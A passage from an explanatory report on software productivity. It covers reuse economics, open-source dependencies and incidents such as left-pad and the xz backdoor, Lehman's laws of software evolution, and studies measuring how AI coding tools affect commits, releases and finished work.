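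IBM estimated *b* at 0.2 and *E* at 1.5. If reused code makes up 60 per cent of a program and only one program uses it, the cost is 1 + 0.6 × (0.2 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.42, or 42 per cent more than writing everything afresh. With more uses, the cost falls:

| Uses | Cost per program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

Using a part five times makes each program 30 per cent cheaper. More complicated parts need more uses to recover their cost. Frakes and Terry report a study by Favaro in which simple data structures recovered their cost after two uses and the most complex component after thirteen.

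The result depends heavily on *b*. Gaffney and Durek put it at 0.85 when a team reuses only source code, because the team still has to work out the requirements, design the program and test it. If the requirements and design come with the code, *b* falls to 0.08. When 60 per cent of a program is reused code, and that code is used very many times, productivity rises by about 10 per cent with the first value and by more than 120 per cent with the second.

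The formula fits HP's results only roughly. HP spent 11 per cent extra to make code reusable, and fitting that code into a product cost 19 per cent as much as writing it. With these figures, the 57 per cent gain on the first product implies that each part was used about four times, which is plausible because HP's parts were used between one and eight times. For the second product, however, the formula gives a gain of at most 34 per cent, below the reported 40 per cent. Frakes and Terry warned that nobody had derived such models from data or tested them against it.

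### Open source and package registries

Open source changed the formula's results because *n* was no longer limited to one company's projects. Package registries, which are online catalogues of code packaged for reuse, then made the code easy to get. When a programmer names a package, a tool downloads it and everything it depends on. Registries provided McIlroy's catalogue and communication link, though most of the parts were free.

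For a package with 100,000 users, each user's share of *E* is practically zero, and other people have usually done that work already. In the table above, going from five uses to a thousand saves another 18 per cent of the original cost. The larger effect is probably on *R*, because having so many possible users makes it worthwhile to write parts that no single company would use twice, and programmers can then find more of what they need. If *R* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the cost falls from 0.52 to 0.28.

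Lampson's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, although these parts are used very unevenly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) counts about 840,000 JavaScript projects published on npm, the language's main registry. Only about 393,000 projects are ever a dependency of another.

Synopsys, which audited software for businesses, examined about 1,000 commercial codebases for its 2024 *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* and found that 77 per cent of the code was open source. Black Duck, which took over the audits, found some open-source code in 97 per cent of codebases for the 2025 edition. With IBM's figure for *b*, a share of 77 per cent would make programmers about 2.6 times as productive. But a program may include a 10,000-line package to use one function, so the open-source share of its code overstates the work saved.

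### Eight trillion dollars

The best-known estimate of what open source is worth comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. As Tidelift explains, they estimated the cost of writing the code from its size, and used data scraped from websites to see what people were using. Rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

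The second figure is about 2,100 times the first. That ratio is roughly the average number of companies that use each dollar's worth of code, so it is another estimate of *n*. Five per cent of open-source developers create 96 per cent of the value.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, thought the paper seemed "fundamentally flawed", though partly helpful, and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. The paper's weakest assumption is that, without open source, each company would write its own copy. Suppose 2,000 companies need a package that costs $1 million to write. Separate copies would cost them $2 billion, but a supplier could write it once and sell it to each of them for $5,000, or $10 million in total. Many companies would also choose to do without the package. The $8.8 trillion estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the value of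 sharing code in general than to the value of open source.

### Was reuse the largest gain?

If reuse made programming 2.6 or 3.5 times as productive, as estimated, its effect was similar to that of FORTRAN (2.5 to 4 times) and larger than that of time-sharing. In *Software Components*, which also supports the claim, Lampson saw little progress in 40 years for people writing a self-contained program from scratch, but a lot for those building a business application on top of a database and a browser.

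Measured gains are smaller. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center reported that reuse increased its output by 53 per cent, from 12.4 to 19 lines a day, similar to HP's results. Of the four studies in Mohagheghi and Conradi's review that measured output including reused code, three found a significant gain. The fourth, *An industrial study of reuse, quality, and productivity*, looked at unplanned reuse and found no consistent effect on productivity.

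QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* reports a much larger gain. Using adaptable templates of business code, one company finished in 5 months a project that would have taken 51 at average productivity. The comparison leaves out the work of writing the templates, so the gain only appears to match Brooks's tenfold figure.

Whether reuse appears to raise productivity can depend on which code people count. An Italian company ran two similar projects and assigned developers to them at random. One had planned reuse, and a quarter of its code was reused. That project typically produced 38 lines per person-hour, against 28 for the other, a gain of 36 per cent. But counting only new code gives 0.75 × 38 = 28.5 lines an hour, and the researchers found no difference between the projects on that measure. Any productivity series that counts only new code will miss most of what reuse contributes.

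Function points should capture reuse better, because they also count reused features, but they leave out reused code that users never see, such as the encryption behind a payroll form. The Finnish project records can't show how much reuse contributed, because they end in 2003, before package registries became central to programming. The US price index for in-house software can't show this either, because it mostly follows programmers' pay.

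On this evidence, reuse is the best candidate for the largest productivity gain since the 1980s, but there is no good reason to rank it above the first high-level languages. It doesn't refute Brooks, because the gain came from thousands of separate projects over several decades. If fitting reused code into a program takes a fifth as much effort as writing it, reuse can reduce effort by at most a factor of five, even in a program made entirely of reused parts.

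### What a dependency can cost later

Gaffney and Durek's formula covers reuse only until the programmer has fitted the reused component into the program. After that, the program still depends on people its owner may never have heard of.

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm after the registry gave one of his package names to the company Kik. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the front of a piece of text until it reached a given length. Many large projects depended on it indirectly, and programmers around the world could not build their software until npm restored it about two hours later. The incident supports d'Agapeyeff's objection, because any of those programmers could have written left-pad in a few minutes.

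Log4j is a much larger package that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its users learned that it treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login form, for example, and the program that logged it would download and run the attacker's code. The volunteers who maintained Log4j could easily fix this flaw, called Log4Shell, in the package itself, but companies had a much harder time finding every copy, because Log4j was often a dependency of another dependency.

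The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, exploited the maintainer's need for help. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in two releases in early 2024. Part of the backdoor was in the downloadable releases but not in the public source repository, so, as with Thompson's compiler, reading the public source would not have revealed all of it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few versions that people relied on.

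Despite these failures, reused code can have fewer serious faults than other code. In one large telecoms product that Mohagheghi and Conradi studied, reused components had 44 to 61 per cent as many faults per line as other components. A larger share of those faults were severe, 37 per cent compared with 27 per cent, but this still works out to 16 to 40 per cent fewer severe faults per line in the reused components. However, a fault in shared code can affect every program that uses it, which for Log4j meant a large part of the world's business software.

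### AI and shared code

AI coding tools make new code take less work to write, which weakens the case for reuse. A programmer who needs left-pad can now have an AI system write those 11 lines and avoid the dependency. The case for reusing an encryption library is stronger, because most of its value comes from years of testing and repair. When a maintainer fixes a shared package, all its users can install the fix, but if 1,000 programs contain their own generated versions, someone has to find and fix the fault in each.

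*AI Copilot Code Quality*, a 2025 report by GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code, found that copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent of all changed lines between 2021 and 2024. The share of lines that programmers moved, often to make them reusable, fell from about 25 per cent to under 10. AI tools spread over the same years, but the report doesn't show that they caused the change. It measures copying within projects and doesn't track whether programmers import fewer packages.

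AI models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code, and nearly 20 per cent of the packages the code called for were invented. The rate was about 5 per cent for commercial models and 22 per cent for open ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a coding agent that tries to install a missing package will get an error. But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the agent will install the attacker's package.

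The effect on maintainers may matter more. Many earn little directly but gain reputation, job offers or customers when people visit their documentation and ask questions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, points out that people who let AI choose their packages typically don't read the packages' code, report bugs or improve the documentation. Maintainers can lose income as a result. Koren and colleagues quote the creator of Tailwind, a popular package for designing web pages, as saying that it was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent.

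Koren and colleagues built an economic model of two opposing effects of AI on open source. AI makes packages easier to use and to write, which should lead to more open source. It also takes away the direct contact with users that maintainers benefit from. In the model, the second effect outweighs the first if maintainers depend on that contact. Developers then share fewer packages, average quality falls, and users end up worse off despite having better tools.

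That result depends on how maintainers earn money. Large companies accounted for 69 per cent of spending on open-source services in 2022, and a company with a support contract keeps paying whether a person or an AI system chose the package. The model also gives the opposite result if only professional developers use AI, because they then write software more cheaply while the final users still deal with maintainers directly. But Koren and colleagues calculate that if AI comes between maintainers and most of their users, maintainers' earnings per user would have to stay very close to today's level to avoid a large decline in open source.

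## Why does software become harder to change as it grows?

A programmer changing a program has to avoid breaking the code around the change, and a larger program has more code to break. Unless someone keeps simplifying the program, each change tends to take more work. This idea comes mainly from a study of one IBM operating system in the 1970s, and later research has supported only part of it. Linux, for example, grew faster as it got larger. In a study of an early AI coding agent, projects sped up for about two months but stayed more complex afterwards.

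### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

In the late 1960s, Meir Lehman studied how IBM could make its programmers more effective. IBM took little notice, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013). But the study gave Lehman data on OS/360, the operating system whose development Fred Brooks had managed. Belady and Lehman analysed 21 releases of OS/360 in *A model of large program development* (1976).

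They measured the system's size in modules, the units into which IBM divided its code. For each release they also had the date and the number of modules that programmers had "handled", or worked on. They used the share of modules handled to measure complexity. They called this measure "clearly inadequate", but they had no data for any other.

The system grew by about 200 modules per release. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout, despite major changes in methods, tools and staffing. But the share of the system they had to handle for each release kept rising. Belady and Lehman fitted a curve to each trend, and together the curves give these figures:

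| | Release 5 | Release 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Size in modules | 1,760 | 4,760 |
| Share of modules handled | 17% | 62% |
| Modules handled | about 300 | about 2,950 |
| Days needed at 11 modules a day | 27 | 268 |
| Net modules added | 200 | 200 |

Programmers handled 1.5 modules for each module they added at release 5, and about 15 at release 20. Actual releases varied a lot around these averages, and work on different releases overlapped.

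Growing the system faster than usual caused trouble. Only three releases added many more than 400 modules. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them the system split into at least two systems. The 400-module limit hardly changed in almost a decade, although IBM's programmers were using more high-level languages and better support tools. Those tools may still have helped programmers put more into each module, which a count of modules would not show.

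Belady and Lehman thought repairs were part of the problem. When programmers worked faster, they had to handle a larger share of the system, which suggested they were making more mistakes and fixing symptoms instead of causes. In Belady and Lehman's model, each round of repairs removes some faults and introduces others. A fault might be an original mistake, a mistake in repairing that mistake, or a mistake in repairing the repair. The number of possible histories for a fault doubles with each round and reaches 64 after six, even if the number of faults stays the same.

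### Programs that are never finished

Lehman first applied his conclusions only to large programs, but he couldn't say exactly what counted as large. In 1980 he divided programs into three types instead:

- **S-type** programs follow a fixed specification. A function that sorts a list either meets its specification or doesn't, and once it does, the work is finished.
- **P-type** programs solve a problem that people can state exactly but can't solve exactly in practice. The rules of chess don't change, but programmers can keep finding better ways to approximate the best move.
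- **E-type** programs are part of the human activity they serve. Payroll systems and operating systems are examples.

E-type programs need constant change, which Brooks later listed among the essential difficulties of software. They need it partly because a new program changes what its users want. For example, once employees can check their hours on their phones, they'll probably ask to swap shifts there too.

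These programs can also become wrong without anyone changing them. Suppose a payroll program assumes that everyone works in the region where the company has its office. If the company later lets people work from home in another region, the program will calculate their tax incorrectly. Lehman concluded that nobody can ever rely on an E-type program to be correct.

### Lehman's eight laws

Lehman published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974 and had eight by 1996. They apply only to E-type programs. In plain words, the list in Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* is:

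| Law | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | Programmers must keep adapting a program, or it satisfies its users less and less. |
| 2. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. |
| 3. Self-regulation | Growth varies around a steady trend, because growing too fast causes problems that slow it down. |
| 4. Constant work rate | A team gets through about the same amount of work throughout a program's life, largely regardless of what its managers decide. |
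| 5. Conservation of familiarity | Each release can change only as much as developers and users can absorb. |
| 6. Continuing growth | Programmers must keep adding features to keep users satisfied. |
| 7. Declining quality | A program seems to get worse unless programmers keep it in line with a changing world. |
| 8. Feedback | Developers, managers and users react to one another, so anyone trying to improve the process has to take all of them into account. |

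Lehman gave different causes for continuing change and continuing growth. Programmers adapt a program because the world has changed. They add features because users eventually get tired of doing by hand what the original budget and schedule left out.

Increasing complexity matters most for productivity. If programmers keep making changes without tidying up, they add more connections between parts of the program, and later changes take longer. If they stop to tidy up, they have less time for new features. Lehman concluded that with limited resources, growth slows either way.

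He also thought feedback might explain why decades of better languages and tools had improved software development so little overall. A tool that speeds up coding may only move the delay to another stage, such as testing.

### Why doubling in size takes eight times as many releases

The computer scientist Władysław Turski expressed the slowdown as an equation in *Reference Model for Smooth Growth of Software Systems* (1996). In his model, a system with *S* modules gains *E*/*S*² modules in the next release, where *E* is the effort per release, assumed constant.

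The square reflects the fact that any module might affect any other. A system of 1,000 modules has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 2,000 has about 2 million. Doubling the size therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs to consider, so the same effort adds only a quarter as many modules.

Turski (2002), in *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited*, put the model in continuous form. If *n* is the number of releases, then:

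```
dS/dn = E/S²
S² dS = E dn
S³/3  = E × n + constant
```

Once the system is much larger than it was at first release, the constant hardly matters, and size is proportional to the cube root of the number of releases. Reaching twice the size therefore takes eight times as many releases in total.

For example, if *E* is 100 million, a system of 1,000 modules gains 100 in its next release. It reaches 2,000 modules after about 23 releases and 4,000 after about 187 more.

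*Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) tested the model on Fastwire, a financial transaction system that grew from 977 to 2,699 modules over 21 releases. Over the whole period, the model fitted the data no better than a straight line did, but it was better at forecasting. With *E* estimated from the first six releases alone, the model's average error over all 21 was about 75 modules, or 3 per cent of the final size.

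Lehman and colleagues also preferred the model to a straight line because no system can grow forever. This is a weak reason, because the model's cube-root curve has no upper limit either.

### Linux grew faster as it got larger

Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, expected Linux's growth to slow down in the same way. They measured 96 versions of its kernel released between March 1994 and January 2000 and found that its growth was accelerating. Their fitted curve implies that developers were adding about 250 lines of code a day at the start and about 1,100 a day by late 1999.

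This doesn't show that individual programmers were getting faster. Linus Torvalds started Linux alone, and by January 2000 its credits listed more than 300 people. Turski's model assumes constant effort, which doesn't hold for a project that attracts hundreds of volunteers.

*The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) extended the record to 810 versions, through August 2008. The kernel's growth accelerated until about 2003 and was closer to a steady rate after that.

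They also found that about 60 per cent of the code supported particular processors or devices. This probably helped Linux avoid the predicted slowdown. The code for a printer rarely affects the code for a sound card, so programmers can add either without checking how it interacts with every other module.

Israeli and Feitelson measured complexity by counting the points in each function where the program chooses between paths, and adding one. The median fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 in 2003 and stayed there. But the total kept rising, and the average fell mainly because developers added many small functions. The count also leaves out connections between functions, which were central to Lehman's argument.

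### Which laws held

Herraiz and colleagues compared nine sets of results on whether open-source software follows Lehman's laws of software evolution. All nine supported the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Most contradicted the laws of increasing complexity, constant work rate and conservation of familiarity. Results for the other three laws conflicted.

The largest study reviewed covered 8,621 projects. Most grew at a steady or falling rate, as Lehman expected, but about 40 per cent sped up, usually large projects with many contributors. Two-thirds of the sample had only one developer, and an abandoned hobby project can look like one slowed by complexity.

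Commercial software may follow Lehman's laws more closely than other software. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis by Pirzada that compared versions of Unix from companies, universities and researchers. Development slowed as the software grew only in the commercial versions. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure, which would fit Lehman's reasoning if companies put new features ahead of tidying up existing code.

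Lehman's law of increasing complexity is especially hard to test because it allows for work to reduce complexity, so any fall can be attributed to that work rather than counted against the law. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) counts the web browser Mozilla as evidence against the law because a redesign reduced the connections between its parts. But a redesign is the kind of work Lehman meant. The more useful finding is that the connections stayed few as the browser grew.

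The choice of measure can also decide the result. Xie, Chen and Neamtiu studied 653 releases of seven open-source programs and confirmed several of Lehman's laws, but whether they confirmed or rejected the rest depended on how they defined those laws. Lehman dismissed the first Linux results as an anomaly, partly because Godfrey and Tu had counted lines instead of modules. Other researchers have found that the two measures give similar results.

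Recent research also suggests that software does not always grow smoothly. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) used entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to track open-source code. Entropy barely changed over 200 commits (saved sets of changes) in some projects, but in others it doubled and then fell by 10 to 50 per cent within 50 commits.

The original evidence was thin too. Derek Jones, who analysed the GCC releases discussed earlier, wrote on his blog Shape of Code (2019) that nobody would give the OS/360 data a second look today, because they contain only 19 measurement points. *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025) criticises researchers for deriving eight laws from one system and finding no new ones since.

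Lehman looked at about five systems. He replied to earlier critics that he had never derived the laws from statistics, and admitted that "strong intuition" had played a part in calling them laws. They are better treated as an experienced observer's hypotheses, and two of them have held up well.

### How maintenance crowds out new work

If both hypotheses hold, a team of fixed size must keep adapting old code while adding new code. Maintenance will then take a growing share of its time and reduce its productivity, even if no single change gets harder.

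Suppose ten programmers can each write 50 small features a year, and one programmer can maintain 250 existing features. In the first year, all ten write new features and finish 500. In the second, two have to maintain those features, so the other eight add only 400. After five years the team has about 1,680 features, and maintaining them takes two-thirds of its time. The total can never pass 2,500, because maintaining that many would take all ten programmers.

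Now suppose a tool doubles the speed of writing new features but doesn't help with maintenance:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Features finished in year 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total after 5 years | about 1,680 | about 2,310 |
| Share of time on maintenance in year 6 | 67% | 92% |
| Features finished in year 6 | about 160 | about 80 |
| Upper limit | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The team with the tool gets more done at first, but by the sixth year it finishes only half as many new features as the other team. A tool that halved maintenance work would raise the limit to 5,000. If complexity also makes each feature harder to maintain, as Lehman thought, the limit is lower. Real teams can avoid coming to a complete stop by hiring people or dropping features that nobody uses.

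### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

AI coding tools have made writing code much faster, so their effect on maintenance matters more than that of earlier tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit many files, run commands and test its own work.

They found 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared how each project changed afterwards with how 1,380 similar projects changed over the same months. The average effects were:

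| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not statistically significant |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not statistically significant |
| Code complexity | +42% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. That gain disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity remained.

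Much of the added complexity came from more code. After adjusting for code size and other differences, He and colleagues attributed a 9 per cent increase in complexity to Cursor itself and found no separate effect on warnings. Developers who wrote the same amount of code by hand might therefore have received about as many warnings.

He and colleagues also found that projects with more complexity and more warnings added fewer lines the following month, as Lehman would have expected. But this can't explain the whole slowdown. By their estimate, complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit, and they found an increase of only 42 per cent. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, projects continued to add code faster.

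The results may not apply to companies, which often have stricter reviews and testing. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor rather than the effect of using any AI. The agents were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

### Can agents reduce complexity?

Teams have often put off simplifying code because the same programmers also had to write new features. An agent could do some of the simplifying while programmers work on features, although someone would still have to review its changes. If this worked, teams could spend less programmer time to get the lasting benefit that Mozilla got from its redesign.

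Cursor's agent could restructure code during the study, but complexity still rose in the average project. A tool that can simplify code evidently doesn't keep complexity down if people mainly use it to add code. GitClear found that programmers were moving less code for reuse, which is consistent with this.

He and colleagues suggest that teams set aside time for restructuring whenever quality measures get worse and require more tests as they add more code. They also propose that coding tools recommend simplifications and offer fewer suggestions for new code when a project becomes too complex. They didn't test any of these ideas.

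It is also unclear how much the extra complexity matters if agents do most of the maintenance. Researchers designed the usual complexity measures for code that people write and read, and an agent may cope better with a tangled function than a person would. But when an agent can't fix a fault, a programmer has to understand the code, perhaps without having read any of it before.

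## How much more software is delivered when AI writes the code?

Programmers who use AI agents write far more code, but deliver only somewhat more software. In the largest study, of more than 100,000 developers, three generations of AI tools together raised commits by about 180 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. A study of 718 companies found no clear increase in finished work. The main reason seems to be that people still have to check, combine and publish what the agents write.

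### Timing individual tasks

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two early studies of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested code as a person typed. In 2023 Peng and colleagues found that developers with Copilot wrote a simple web server about 56 per cent faster. In three company trials with 4,867 developers, which Cui and colleagues first reported in 2024, access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent.

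A trial on more realistic work had the opposite result, with tasks taking 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced developers of large open-source projects. They chose 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

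The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, that is like expecting to take 46 minutes, taking 71, and later estimating 48. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 38 to 39 per cent.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them well, so they needed less help. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The fifth factor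 was the developers' over-optimism about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it seemed faster. Developers also wrote 47 per cent more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. They may have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required, though the evidence for this was mixed.

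### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time the original developers took by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so the results don't establish a gain.

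METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

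Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52 per cent. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

The tasks that developers did submit show more modest differences. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. The developer whom AI helped most was 25 per cent faster. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers chose not to submit.

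The time a task takes has also become harder to measure, because a developer may start an agent on it and do something else while the agent works. Several developers told METR they found it hard to say how long such a task had taken.

Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions, which were wrong in the 2025 trial. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people in the trial had misjudged AI's effect.

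Estimates based on records of what agents did can also be too high. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The staff appeared to be 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks, but the researcher considered this a soft upper bound. The estimate is probably too high partly because people ask agents for things they would otherwise have done without. A chart that would have taken three hours by hand counts as three hours saved, even if nobody would have spent that time on it.

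### From lines of code to releases

Finishing a task faster has little value if the result never reaches users, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks developers' work from lines of code to releases. It combines public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and two kinds of coding agent. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task and return a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it joins the shared code.

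Each person who adopted a tool was compared with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using the same tools unseen. The gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
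| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when interactive agents were added, and 180 per cent when autonomous agents were added too. These gains mostly shrink between commit and release. The gain in pull requests from autonomous agents is an exception, because those agents deliver their work as pull requests.

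Lines of code are again the least reliable count, since agents tend to write longer code than necessary. The last column adds up effects on different people, those who started using autocomplete in 2022 and those who started using agents in 2025, so no single group of developers changed 17 times as many lines.

The percentages are averages across developers, many of whom had written little code before. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter and 62 per cent among the most active. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 6 and another from 20 to 32, their average gain is 130 per cent, but their combined commits rise by only 73 per cent.

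People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make it look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23 per cent after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods could therefore account for some of the AI gains, but hardly for a doubling of commits.

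The release figures are less certain, because most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption and so were left out of that comparison. Among people who adopted interactive agents, releases rose by 29 per cent for Claude Code users but barely changed for users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. For instance, someone has to check that a set of commits makes sense as one pull request. The result depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

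An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. A factory with 100 engines can't finish more than 100 cars, however many bodies it has. A high elasticity means plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When the elasticity is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a limit.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25, fairly close to fixed proportions. In their model, the gain at one stage is:

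```
gain = [w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r)
r    = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity
```

*A* is how many times as much output arrives from the previous stage, and *w* is the weight of that output. With an elasticity of 0.25, *r* is −3.

As an illustration, suppose there is only one stage, and AI-side output and human work have equal weights of 0.5. If AI-side output rises by 180 per cent, *A* is 2.8, and the gain is (0.5/2.8³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.24. Other increases give:

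| Increase in AI-side output | Increase in final output |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 180% | 24% |
| 900% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

A weight of 0.75, not 0.5, fits the autocomplete data best, but the model applies it five times between lines of code and releases. With that weight, a tool that wrote unlimited code and helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Autocomplete had already raised them by about that much. Agents raised them more, presumably because they also help with files, commits and pull requests.

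The model is very simplified. Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match five numbers, and they assumed that people spend the same time on each stage as before. The 26 per cent limit applies only under that assumption. If a developer spends half the week writing code and half on later stages, and AI takes over the writing, moving all the freed time to the later stages could double output. Amdahl's law, the speed-up formula discussed earlier, gives the same limit.

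### Finished work at 718 companies

Many public GitHub projects are hobbies, and hobbyists may have no reason to publish regular releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies instead. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

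| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |

These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at a company, including people who hardly used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues. An issue is a task in a company's tracking system, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and it counts as resolved once the work is in use. Agents had a small positive effect on the number of resolved issues, but it was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The number of completed projects did not increase significantly either.

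Chen and Stratton checked whether companies had started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average. They also found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but for engineers they could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8 per cent.

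*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026, and found a similar rise in pull requests. Engineers who started using the tools completed about 24 per cent more pull requests than the researchers would otherwise have expected. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the gain was additional.

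The gain at Microsoft also lasted longer than the one in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where it disappeared after two months. Microsoft's gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may be one reason the gain lasted longer.

The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. When tested on a date when nothing had changed, their method correctly found no effect, but engineers chose whether to use the tools. Completed pull requests have at least passed review, though they may be smaller than before, and the study doesn't show whether Microsoft's customers received more software.

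### The wait for review

In code review, someone other than the author usually reads a change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and more changes needed revision. They blame this bottleneck for the small gain in finished work.

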